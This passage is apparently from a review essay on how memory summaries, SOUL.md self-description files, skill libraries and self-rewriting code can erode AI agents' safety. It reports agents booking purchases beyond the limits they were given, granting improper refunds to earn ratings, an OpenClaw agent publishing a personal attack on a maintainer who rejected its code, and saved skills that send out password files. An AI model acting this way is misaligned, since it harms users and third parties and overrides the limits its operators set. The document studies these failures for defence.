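The May note is a fair summary of the March note. By August the line about big purchases had not come up for a while, so the assistant dropped it and changed "trains" to "travel". Under the August note, the assistant may book a 900-euro flight, which the user never allowed. The next rewrite will start from the August note, so the error will probably remain.

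Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give a similar example, in which a liking for mildly spicy food turns into a love of very spicy food and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. They offer it as an illustration and did not measure how often it happens. They also propose a formula for the distance between a memory and the facts:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K))

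M_T is the memory after T rewrites, and K is the true content. E is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and sim compares two such lists, giving 1 when they point in the same direction. If each rewrite adds at most ε to the distance between the memory and the true content, that distance can reach T × ε after T rewrites. If the agent corrects its notes against an unedited log after every N rewrites, the distance stays at or below about N × ε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With 100 rewrites and a correction after every ten, the limit is about a tenth of what it would be without corrections.

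This result assumes that the correction works, and Lam and colleagues present their framework as a proposal for others to test. The formula may also be a poor guide to changes that affect values. "Ask before booking" and "Book without asking" share a subject and most of their words, so E may well place these opposite instructions close together. An assessor would learn more by telling the agent to book the flight and seeing whether it asks first.

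Packer and colleagues measured how much a summary can lose. They had a language model write questions about details from five earlier chat sessions, then put the questions to GPT-4. It answered 32.1% correctly when it had only a summary of the sessions, and 92.5% when it ran as a MemGPT agent that could search the full messages. The summary was a stand-in for repeated summarising, and the questions deliberately asked for details, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary use. The test also measured lost facts, so it doesn't show that preferences tend to drift in a permissive direction.

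The model can correct a summary if the originals are kept, as they are in MemGPT's recall storage. But it has to search for them, and nothing in "Book travel without asking" would prompt it to look for a missing exception. A builder can store permissions and limits word for word where the summariser never rewrites them, so that the model doesn't have to suspect that something is missing.

### Self-description files in OpenClaw

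Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* lists seven text files that supply an OpenClaw agent's prompts, covering its operating rules, scheduled work, identity, long-term memory, "soul", tools and user. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* template from January 2026 has the agent start each session by reading `SOUL.md`, on who the agent is, then `USER.md`, on the person it helps, and then the notes from today and yesterday. In a direct chat with its user, the agent also reads its long-term memory.

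OpenClaw advises people to use `SOUL.md`, a self-description file, for voice, stance and style, and to keep operating rules in `AGENTS.md`. In practice, the separation is less strict. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's guide to its agents, lists values among the contents of `SOUL.md`, along with personality and communication style. The default file contains both a line about being concise and an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. An agent that opens the file to adjust its tone can therefore edit its rule on public actions in the same step.

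OpenClaw's default file ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." Just above that is a request that the agent tell the user about any change. The request is sensible, but it is only text in the file that the agent is editing. An operator who needs to know about every change should have a separate program compare the file with its last approved version.

### Safety after three rounds of bug fixing

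Shao, Ren and colleagues tested whether stored experience alone can weaken an agent's safety. One of their tests used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its earlier attempts and reads them before later tasks. They ran it for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, using Qwen3-Coder-480B with its weights fixed. Then they gave the model 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, once without the memory and once with the memory from the final round.

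| | Without memory | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Out of 160 requests, refusals fell from 159 to 87, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 answers after evolution were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The judge, GPT-4o, presumably gave them the intermediate scores meant for code that was irrelevant or only partly worked. A drop of 72 refusals is far too large to be explained by randomness in the outputs.

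The agent wrote these memories itself while repairing ordinary software, and its tasks had nothing to do with malware. The result is therefore evidence that misevolution can arise from routine work.

What in the context caused the drop in refusals is less clear. Before evolution, the system prompt was one sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also included an instruction to learn from previous successful tasks and use those strategies to complete the current one. That instruction alone could lower refusals, and so could a long stretch of text about finishing coding jobs. Separating these effects from the content of the lessons would take another run with the same instruction and neutral text. An operator has reason to worry either way, because a real agent also reads its memories together with an instruction to use them. But if the instruction caused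 most of the drop, deleting a few bad lessons may not restore the refusals.

The result also comes from a single model. Shao and colleagues took the memory only after the third round, so the result doesn't show whether refusals fell gradually or all at once.

### Learning from rewarded shortcuts

Shao and colleagues also studied agents that read a record of which actions had gone well. They wrote 40 cases by hand in customer service, sales, medicine and finance. Each case contained six past experiences, three successes and three failures, followed by a new request. The researchers chose the experiences so that an action with a good record would be wrong for the new request.

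In the service cases, the prompt listed how often each possible action had succeeded, with success defined as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90. In one case, the customer asks what the exchange policy is. The right response is to explain it, but a model that follows the record may issue a refund. In a medical case where the record favoured reassurance, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

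The test covered seven models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judged the answers. When the memory was empty, no model gave an unsafe answer. With the staged memories, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of users or of the business in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. The average rate was 71.8%, and a reminder to treat the memories only as references reduced it to 51.4%.

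These cases show that a capable model will often make a bad decision by following a biased record. They can't show how often an agent's own record becomes biased, because the records were biased from the start. The cases also gave the model a target. When a model has read that success means a score of 90, both the record and the target can lead it to offer the refund, so removing the target might reduce the effect.

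For that reason, Shao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the memory started empty. One model played customers, another played the service agent, and a third rated each response. The agent stored the ratings and retrieved them for later requests. The simulation ran for 100 rounds with Qwen2.5-72B as the agent's frozen model. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests.

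The agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. In this run the agent accumulated the memories itself, but the customers and the ratings were simulated.

The timing suggests a trigger, but the evidence is thin. Each check used ten test requests, so one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, and anything that happened between checks was not measured. The explanation of the cause also relies on reading the logs. A stronger test would be to delete the record of that refund, rerun the simulation several times from round 50, and see whether the collapse still occurred.

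The simulated feedback may have been harsher than feedback from real customers. The paper's appendix includes a rater prompt for an agent selling a drone. Under that prompt, the agent scores high only if it lies about what the drone can do, and an honest answer gets at most 0.2 out of 1. If the refund simulation used a similar rater, the agent was learning from ratings that penalised good conduct, and an agent with ordinary customers might change more slowly or not at all. Anyone repeating the experiment should report what fraction of the ratings rewarded the wrong action.

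### The same cases on newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the staged test on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026). They again used 40 cases with prepared experiences and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the answers. Several of these researchers had also worked on the original study, so this extends the finding to newer models but isn't an independent check.

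Averaged over the 11 models, the unsafe rates were as follows.

| Scenario | No memory | With memory | Range with memory, leaving out Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 1% | 89% | 90–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 50–100% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 0–60% |
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 70–100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answer in any scenario, with or without memory. With staged memories, GPT-5.2 gave an unsafe answer in every service and sales case, half of the medical cases and none of the financial ones. A newer or more capable model therefore doesn't guarantee safe answers, but the effect isn't inevitable. Liu and colleagues do not explain why Claude's answers stayed safe. An operator choosing a model for an agent with this kind of memory could run the same cases in an afternoon.

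The sales figures are harder to interpret because ten of the models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of sales cases before they read any memory, whereas the original study found no unsafe answers without memory in any scenario. Either the newer models are more willing to mislead a buyer or something in the set-up differed. In sales, the memory made an existing problem worse. The service and medical scenarios are better evidence of change because almost all their unsafe answers appeared only after the researchers added the experiences. Each scenario had only ten cases per model, so a difference of 10 or 20 points between two models means little.

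### What agents copied from a social network

Liu and colleagues also tested self-edits to OpenClaw's `SOUL.md`. They connected agents to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, for 48 hours and recorded how the agents changed. Each agent started with one of three versions of the file. The least cautious version instructed agents to trust others unconditionally, and the most cautious one instructed them to put security first and verify what they were told.

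The four models differed greatly in how much they edited their own files. The weaker ones read posts without changing their files, while MiniMax-M2.1 edited its `SOUL.md` heavily. Agents that began with the most cautious version of the file tended not to edit it. A builder can therefore influence how much an agent rewrites its self-description by choosing what the first version contains, but making the file read-only gives more protection.

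To test whether the edits had weakened the agents, the researchers gave all four models the file that MiniMax-M2.1 had revised from the middle version. They then tried 30 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. Every model resisted the attacks as well or better with the edited file. For example, 16 of the 30 attacks worked on Qwen3-32B before the edits and 10 after, while the number for DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 7 to 4.

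This result shows that self-editing doesn't always erode safety. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the agents read, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook discussed safety awareness. Agents that spent two days on a forum with other interests might have changed differently. The test also covered only resistance to hidden instructions and only one edited file. An agent could become more suspicious of web pages and also more willing to help its user do harm.

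The agents changed more than `SOUL.md`. They stored what they learned in six forms, including new text files, logs, skill files and changes to Python code. The researchers tested only the `SOUL.md` edits because the other changes were hard to reproduce. An assessor who monitors only that file will also leave the other changes unchecked.

### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally then appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh saw it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. Many people have since cited the case as an example of an agent's values drifting, so it matters which parts of the story are supported by evidence.

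The firmest evidence is the account's public activity log on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, which Shambaugh analysed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. During that time it submitted the code, published the attack (eight hours in) and later apologised. A person would struggle to keep up that pace, so the log is good evidence that a program was running the account, but it does not contain the operator's messages to the agent. Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case at the time, thought an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack by itself, but pointed out that a person could also easily prompt one to do it.

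The rest comes from the operator, who came forward anonymously. In the statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They say they gave it little guidance, mostly in replies of five to ten words, and did not order the attack or read it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, they told it to act more professionally. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they left it running for six more days.

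The operator also published what they said was the agent's `SOUL.md`. It includes the description "scientific programming God", an instruction to have strong opinions, and the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." It contains no jailbreak (trick wording meant to get past a model's safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone. It also lacks the instruction, found in OpenClaw's current default file, to check before acting in public.

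The central question for anyone studying self-edits is whether the agent wrote any of those combative lines, and it has no answer. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The file invited the agent to edit it, and The Shamblog finds that many of its lines resemble AI writing. Others have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" The file also required the agent to report its edits, but the operator mentions no such report. That could mean the operator wrote the lines, the agent ignored the rule, or nobody was paying attention.

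Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human was posing as an agent at 5%. In the 75% case, the operator could have written a combative file that the agent acted on, or the agent could have gradually made the file combative through its own edits. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of the combative lines and the agent wrote others. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target of the attack.

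Only in the second history would self-editing have caused a value-relevant change. Showing that this happened would require an earlier version of the file and evidence that the agent behaved differently under that version. The published file may be incomplete or invented. A copy on the agent's blog matched it except for the last several lines, which were missing, but the operator could also post to that blog. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so a change of model could have altered the agent's behaviour even if the file had stayed the same.

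The agent's own account doesn't show who added "Don't stand down" to `SOUL.md`. In a GitHub comment, it wrote that its operator had told it after the attack to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but it also appeared to name itself as that operator. A model produces such an explanation from whatever is in its context and has no private record of who edited its files. A dated history of `SOUL.md`, stored where the agent could not alter it and labelled with the account that made each change, would have shown whether the agent or the operator had added that line.

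## Skill libraries built from past tasks

An agent that has worked out how to publish a picture or restart a server can also store the steps as a skill and retrieve them for a similar task. Two studies from 2026 tested agents with and without libraries of such skills, and both found that the agents usually did more harm with them. This is surprising because most skills don't mention priorities, so a library might be expected to make an agent more able without changing what it is willing to do.

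### Voyager

Today's skill libraries follow a design from an agent that played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools but have no fixed goal. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, ran the agent on GPT-4 without changing the model's weights. Everything it learned went into a library of short programs. One cycle works like this:

1. GPT-4 chooses the next task. Its prompt contains an overall aim (to discover as many different things as possible), the agent's belongings and surroundings, and a list of past successes and failures.
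2. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, drafts a suggestion for the task. The scaffold converts this draft and the latest feedback from the game into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It then retrieves the five skills whose descriptions are most similar.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, which can call the retrieved skills.
4. The scaffold runs the program in the game and returns the results. A message might report that the agent needs two more planks, or an error might show that the game has no acacia axe. GPT-4 then repairs the program.
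5. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
6. If the check succeeds, the scaffold adds the program to the library, filed under an embedding of its description.

Step 5, the acceptance test, checks only whether the agent completed the task. A program that got planks by tearing down a villager's house would pass. The test also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

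The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Wang and colleagues then removed one part at a time. With tasks in random order, the agent found 93% fewer items, because it was given many tasks before it had the tools for them. Without the check in step 5, it found 73% fewer. Without the library, it did well at first and then levelled off. These figures are for a 2023 model, but later systems kept the same parts.

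The library was also useful outside the world where the agent built it. In a new world, with an empty inventory, the agent solved each of four unfamiliar tasks on every attempt, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it took 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt at a diamond pickaxe. Another agent, AutoGPT, solved none of the four tasks alone but solved three at least once with Voyager's library. Skills can therefore pass between agents, and an assessor may find that a library contains skills from an agent nobody has tested.

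### Skill files

By 2026 a skill was usually a folder containing a text file called `SKILL.md`, often with scripts that the text refers to. The kitchenware agent from the first section might save this one:

```
refund-order/
    SKILL.md
    find_order.py

SKILL.md:
    name: refund-order
    description: Refund an order when the customer gives
                 an order number.
    1. Run find_order.py with the order number.
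    2. Call issue_refund with the amount it prints.
    3. Report success only if the tool confirms the refund.
```

Each line is reasonable, and step 3 is a useful precaution. But the skill leaves out the postcode check, like the refund script in the first section.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Memento-Skills*, describe a complete system that writes and revises such folders. It starts with five basic skills, including web search, and then repeats this cycle:

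1. A router, which is a small model that matches tasks to skills, picks a skill. If none fits, the agent can write one.
2. The main model works through the task with the skill in its context.
3. A judge compares the answer with the correct one, and the scaffold updates the skill's success rate.
4. If the answer was wrong, a model reads the trajectory and picks out the skill most responsible. It then rewrites that skill's text or code. If the skill has failed too often, the model tries a different approach or writes a new skill.
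5. The scaffold generates a test case, runs the changed skill on it and has the judge score the result. If the skill fails, the scaffold restores the old version.
6. The agent tries the task again with the changed skill, up to a fixed number of times.

The weights of the main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, stayed fixed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, the system scored 38.7%, compared with 17.9% with all skill rewriting switched off. On GAIA, whose questions require browsing and other tools, it scored 66.0%, compared with 52.3% without rewriting. The library grew to 235 skills on the exam and 41 on GAIA.

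Unlike Voyager's, the acceptance test in step 5 can undo a bad edit, but it too checks only the answer. Zhou and colleagues leave for future work whether a skill solves its task without breaking anything else. On GAIA, the agent never used most of its learned skills during the final test, because the new questions had little in common with the old ones. An operator who tests an agent on a few dozen tasks may likewise never trigger most of the agent's skills.

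Zhou and colleagues trained the router in advance, with gradient updates, to predict which skill would work instead of which one most resembled the task. Its first choice was suitable in only 58% of their test tasks.

### Harmless skills and harmful requests

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues asked whether harmless skills make an agent more dangerous when it is given a harmful request. They started from trajectories in which an agent had completed a harmless task without errors or unsafe actions. A model condensed these into skills, which were short documents with a title, a line on when to use the skill, two to six steps and a way to check the result. One example explains how to download a picture, edit it and post it on social media. No harmful requests were used in writing or choosing the skills.

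The experiments used five models: Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano. Three benchmarks supplied 316 harmful requests, each paired with a related harmless one. AgentHarm covers misuse of online services, such as fraud and harassment. LPS-Bench covers computer use, and SafeAgentBench has the agent operate a simulated household. In runs with skills, the scaffold retrieved the three skills closest in meaning to each request. Runs without skills used the same model, system prompt, tools and starting conditions.

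The main measure was the unsafe action rate, the share of runs on harmful requests in which the agent carried out at least one action that broke the safety rules. A run counts even if the agent then failed to finish what the user wanted. These are the averages over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark:

| | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the harmless task | 53.7% | 64.0% |
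| Took at least one unsafe action on a harmful request | 43.1% | 53.4% |
| Completed the harmful request | 25.3% | 31.4% |

Success on harmless tasks and the unsafe action rate both rose by 10.3 percentage points. The unsafe action rate rose in all 15 combinations, by between 1.2 points (Nemotron-30B on LPS-Bench) and 21 points (gpt-oss-20b on SafeAgentBench). Skills that experts curated without using any agent runs raised it by 12.7 points, so the effect doesn't depend on an agent having written the skills badly.

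Next, the researchers let each model's library improve for 100 steps on AgentHarm and SafeAgentBench. An editing model proposed changes based on how harmless tasks had gone, and the system kept a change only if it raised the score on other harmless tasks. Success on harmless tasks rose by another 9.6 points on average. The unsafe action rate rose by 4.9 points and completion of harmful requests by 5.4. Every library ended with a higher unsafe action rate than it started with, although no edit was rewarded for harmful behavior.

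Zhang and colleagues tested what in the skills mattered by replacing the matching skills with other text. The unsafe action rate was 53.4% with matching skills, 43.4% with random skills from the same library, and 39.1% with neutral text of the same length. The rate with random skills was almost exactly the rate without skills. The increase therefore depends on the skills being relevant to the request, and neither a longer prompt nor the mere presence of skills explains it.

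In tests with Qwen3-30B, removing the numbered steps from the skills lowered the unsafe action rate by 19.4 points on SafeAgentBench, 13.9 on AgentHarm and 7.7 on LPS-Bench. On SafeAgentBench and AgentHarm, the agent was slightly safer with the remaining descriptions than with no skills. The distilled skills also produced more unsafe behaviour than the original trajectories did, by 16.0, 5.9 and 6.2 points on the three benchmarks. Distilling changes the wording, length and structure of the text together, so this comparison can't show which change is responsible.

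### Added competence or changed values

An agent may take more unsafe actions because it has become more willing to, or because it has become better at requests it was already willing to attempt. The unsafe action rate can be written as a product:

unsafe action rate = a × c

Here a is the share of harmful requests that the agent attempts, and c is the share of those attempts that reach an unsafe action. A skill that raises only c adds competence, but one that raises a is relevant to values because it changes what the agent refuses. Zhang and colleagues report only the product of a and c.

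Competence explains the averages fairly well. With skills, the agents completed 1.19 times as many harmless tasks as before. If c grew by the same factor and a stayed the same, the unsafe action rate would rise from 43.1% to about 51%, close to the observed 53.4%. The results for random skills also fit this explanation, since a procedure for an unrelated job wouldn't help the agent with a harmful request.

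The individual results fit the competence explanation much less well. With skills, Nemotron-30B gained 23.7 points on LPS-Bench's harmless tasks, but its unsafe action rate rose by only 1.2 points. GPT-5.4-nano gained only 2.7 points on SafeAgentBench's harmless tasks, while its unsafe action rate rose by 15.3 points. If competence were the whole explanation, larger gains on harmless tasks should come with larger rises in unsafe actions, but the correlation across the 15 combinations is about −0.6. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because there are only 15 results and they come from three very different benchmarks.

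Zhang and colleagues also describe a case in which a user asked an agent without skills to microwave a mobile phone, and it pointed out the danger and refused. With a harmless skill in its context, the agent again recognised the risk, but put the phone in the microwave and switched it on. The first refusal wasn't due to a lack of ability, so the skill seems to have changed the agent's decision. One possible reason is that a list of steps reads like an instruction to carry them out. The higher rates for distilled skills than for raw trajectories fit this explanation, though clear steps are also easier to follow.

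Both effects are probably at work, in unknown proportions. They could be separated by counting refusals, or by using harmful requests so simple that the agent can already perform every step, since c would then be close to 1 and any increase would have to come from a. The household tasks in SafeAgentBench come closest to this, and they showed the largest average increase, 15.7 points. But the agents failed about a third of that benchmark's harmless tasks, so ability still mattered.

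Until someone runs such a test, it would be wrong to cite the 10.3 points as a measure of changed values. They measure extra harm, which an operator has to deal with whatever the cause. In the same study, a guard that checked each tool call before it ran reduced that harm. All five models were small and already acted unsafely on many harmful requests. A model that refuses more firmly might react differently, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the previous section's memory tests.

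### Harm carried into new sessions

In that study, harmful requests came only after the library was complete. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens when some of the tasks an agent learns from are malicious.

In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The hook would send local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, another user asks for the standard hooks in a new session. The agent finds the saved skill and writes a hook that sends out the settings files, although the second user asked for nothing harmful.

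The harm returns only if the agent writes the unsafe procedure into a skill, retrieves that skill for a later task, and follows it. Mao and colleagues built a test that records each of these steps separately. It has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21. In each episode, the agent gets three malicious tasks and then three related harmless ones, and this pattern runs three times. After every three tasks, the agent's learning method updates the skills. The episode ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Each task starts in a clean environment with no chat history, so only the skill library can carry anything forward.

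The researchers combined four agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five published methods for learning skills, and also tested the method built into Hermes. All 21 combinations wrote at least one unsafe skill, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. With a second judge model, the last count was 14.

Rates of harm varied widely between methods. With EvoSkill, the agents caused harm in 25% to 31% of the new session's tasks, while with SkillOpt they caused none. A library could be both useful and harmful. Codex with a method called AutoSkill completed 85% of the harmless tasks in the new session and caused harm in 29%.

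The malicious tasks made up half of the learning phase and account for most of the harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The study is therefore evidence about agents that strangers or hostile users can reach, but it provides little evidence about agents that learn only from ordinary work.

Some of the learning methods also received feedback that favoured harm. SkillOpt and SkillsVote counted a completed malicious task as a success. EvoSkill learns from failures, and in this experiment a refused malicious task counted as a failure. An attacker might well give such feedback, but an operator would be unlikely to. The feedback can't fully explain the harm, because AutoSkill learns from every task regardless of the outcome, and agents using it still caused harm in 15% to 29% of the new session's tasks.

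All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results for Claude Code aren't evidence about Anthropic's models. They show how one model behaves in different scaffolds. Another model might refuse more of the malicious tasks and so save fewer skills from them. The tasks were also selected for success: an automated attacker searched for patterns that worked, and the researchers built the episodes around the three that kept working. The 15 combinations therefore show that harm can spread through a skill library, but not how often it does in practice.

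A follow-up with two of the combinations suggests that a few malicious tasks are enough to raise the rate of harm in a new session. The rate was 16% before any malicious task, 35% after three and 41% after nine. The 16% starting rate is puzzling because agents without learned skills caused almost no harm in the main experiment, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The three patterns behind the episodes show how an unsafe step gets into a useful skill:

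- **A misleading label.** The agent saves a harmful procedure under an ordinary name, such as "monitoring", and later runs it for someone who wants real monitoring.
- **A lost limit.** The skill keeps a useful automation but drops the restriction on which data it may touch or where it may send them.
- **An overlong chain.** The agent saves the whole sequence of collecting, processing and sending data, then runs all of it for someone who needs only the first part.

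Whether this is a change in values depends on why the agent follows the skill. An agent that believes the team's standard hook sends settings files to that address has been misinformed. An assessor can test this by stating in the task that settings files must stay on the machine. If the agent then leaves out the harmful step, it was acting on a false belief. If it still sends the files, its priorities have shifted. Mao and colleagues did not run this test. A lost limit is more like the missing postcode check, because the skill leads the agent to skip a precaution it would otherwise take.

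### Tools with security holes

Saved code can be dangerous even when it was written for a benign task. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. During the first task, the agent could write a tool, for example one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second task called for the same kind of tool in a riskier situation, such as unpacking an archive that contains a file name designed to overwrite a system file. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

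Across eight models, the agents were unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 56%, and GPT-4o the highest, 76%. In 34.5% of cases, the saved tool had a security hole. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required.

Insecure code can come from a lack of skill, so it is not in itself a value change. The agent's priorities would be in question only if it knew about the security flaw and used the tool anyway because that was quicker.

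Shao and colleagues also describe no run of the second task without the saved tool, so the experiment doesn't measure change. The same models might have written equally insecure code from scratch. The researchers' prompt also pushed the agents to make tools and finish quickly, with the line "Creating helpful tools will be rewarded" and an imaginary million dollars for a correct solution.

The researchers wrote five further cases by hand, one of which is harder to classify. In it, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. Later it used the tool on medical data and left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The change is value-relevant if the agent would have removed those columns when starting from scratch, because having the tool made it drop a precaution. If it would have missed them anyway, it just didn't know enough about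 medical privacy.

Agents can also build tools from outside code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each into a tool. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of them, and GPT-4o refused 0.3%. These low rates may partly reflect the prompt, which told the models to read mainly the project's introduction and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers added an instruction to assess safety first, Qwen3-235B refused 69%, so it could detect much of the malicious code but rarely looked for it unless told to.

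### Inspecting a skill library

Unsafe skills rarely look unsafe. In the study by Mao and colleagues, a judge model scored how legitimate they appeared from 1 to 5, and AutoSkill's averaged about 4, where a 4 means that only a reviewer thinking about security would notice the problem. An assessor should therefore compare each skill with the trajectory it came from and with how the agent did the job before. Any check, approval or limit missing from the skill needs an explanation. The assessor should also read the scripts as carefully as `SKILL.md` and list the addresses they contact and the permissions they use.

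A skill should also state when it does not apply, which might have stopped the customer-data tool from reaching medical records. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which each skill has a version number, conditions for its use, and criteria that a program can check, such as required steps and forbidden actions. Before a task, a judge model removes skills that resemble the task but clearly don't fit it. Skill-V also trains the model's weights, so its benchmark scores don't show how much the format contributes.

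These conditions can also drift. Skill-V treats a criterion as possibly too strict if it rejects a run that succeeded. A refund can succeed without a postcode, so the postcode check could be flagged this way. Skill-V's updates must not change certain protected constraints, and an operator using this format would want the postcode check to be one of them.

Systems differ in how they bring skills into the context. According to Mao and colleagues, Hermes shows the model a list of names and descriptions, and the model chooses which skills to open. AutoSkill retrieves up to five skills by similarity, and SkillOpt puts its whole document into every task. When an agent chooses skills by their descriptions, editing one line of a description can bring an old skill into tasks where the agent never used it before.

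Because of retrieval, test requests should also resemble the agent's past work. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, only matching skills raised the average unsafe action rate, while random ones left it almost unchanged. A standard set of harmful requests may be unrelated to the agent's work, so the agent would retrieve poorly matched skills and the test could miss the effect. For example, an agent that has spent a month publishing marketing pictures should be tested on harmful requests that involve publishing pictures. The test log should record which skills the agent retrieved for each request, because a safe result with no relevant skill loaded doesn't test the library.

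The assessor also needs to know whose tasks produced each skill and what the learning method counted as success. If any customer can give the agent a task and rate the result, an attacker can too. An unsafe skill is worth removing even if it has caused no harm so far, because a later task might match it. In six of the 21 combinations in the study by Mao and colleagues, the agent wrote unsafe skills and then caused no harm in the new session, but that session had only three tasks per episode.

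## Coding agents that rewrite their own program

Adding a skill gives an agent a new procedure but doesn't change the program that loads skills, runs tools and asks for approval. Because that program is code, coding agents can edit it, and several research groups have let such agents rewrite their own programs. These edits can change the code that limits a refund or records what the agent did. The two best-known systems date from 2025, but the idea is older, and its original version had a strict rule that protected the agent's goals.

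### The Gödel machine

In *Goedel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its goal. The goal is a utility function, u, which gives each possible future a number. The program searches for mathematical proofs about possible rewrites, and makes a rewrite only if it can prove that

E[u | rewrite now] > E[u | keep the present program]

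Here E is the average over possible futures, weighted by how likely they are. Both sides use the same u, which is the present goal, even when the rewrite would replace that goal.

A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it first proves that the change is useful according to the present function. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the objection that the machine might swap in a bogus function that promises huge rewards. For example, a Gödel machine that answers a shop's mail might have the goal of settling complaints within the refund policy. Collecting five-star ratings would be an easier goal, but a successor with that goal would give money away. That outcome is worse by the present goal, so the machine would reject the rewrite.

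The drawback of this rule is that the machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that for real AI systems this rules out nearly every improvement. For example, a tool for running tests sounds helpful to a coding agent, but it may confuse a model that learned to work with a different tool, and nobody can prove whether it will help.

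### When an agent keeps its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked a more general question that does not depend on proofs. When will a rational agent that can change its own goal leave the goal alone? The answer turns on how the agent values a future in which it has changed. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent values the future by whatever goal it will have at the time.
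- An ignorant agent uses its present goal, but plans as if a change to itself would make no difference to how it acts later.
- A realistic agent uses its present goal and foresees that its later self will act on the new one.

In an example with invented numbers, the shop agent's present goal gives it one point for each complaint it settles within policy and deducts two for each refund that breaks policy. It expects to settle 80 of 100 complaints within policy and give no improper refunds, for a score of 80. If it switched to counting five-star ratings, it would collect 95 of them, but it would settle only 50 complaints within policy and give 50 improper refunds. Under its present goal, that would score 50 − 100 = −50.

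| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 80 | 95 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 80 | 80 | Indifferent, so it may switch by accident |
| Realistic | 80 | −50 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues show that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for what they call the realistic agent, which anticipates how modifying itself would change its behavior and judges the results by its current goal. Their result applies to ideal agents that plan perfectly, and "harmless" means harmless by the agent's own goal. A realistic agent that starts with a badly written goal will protect that goal just as carefully.

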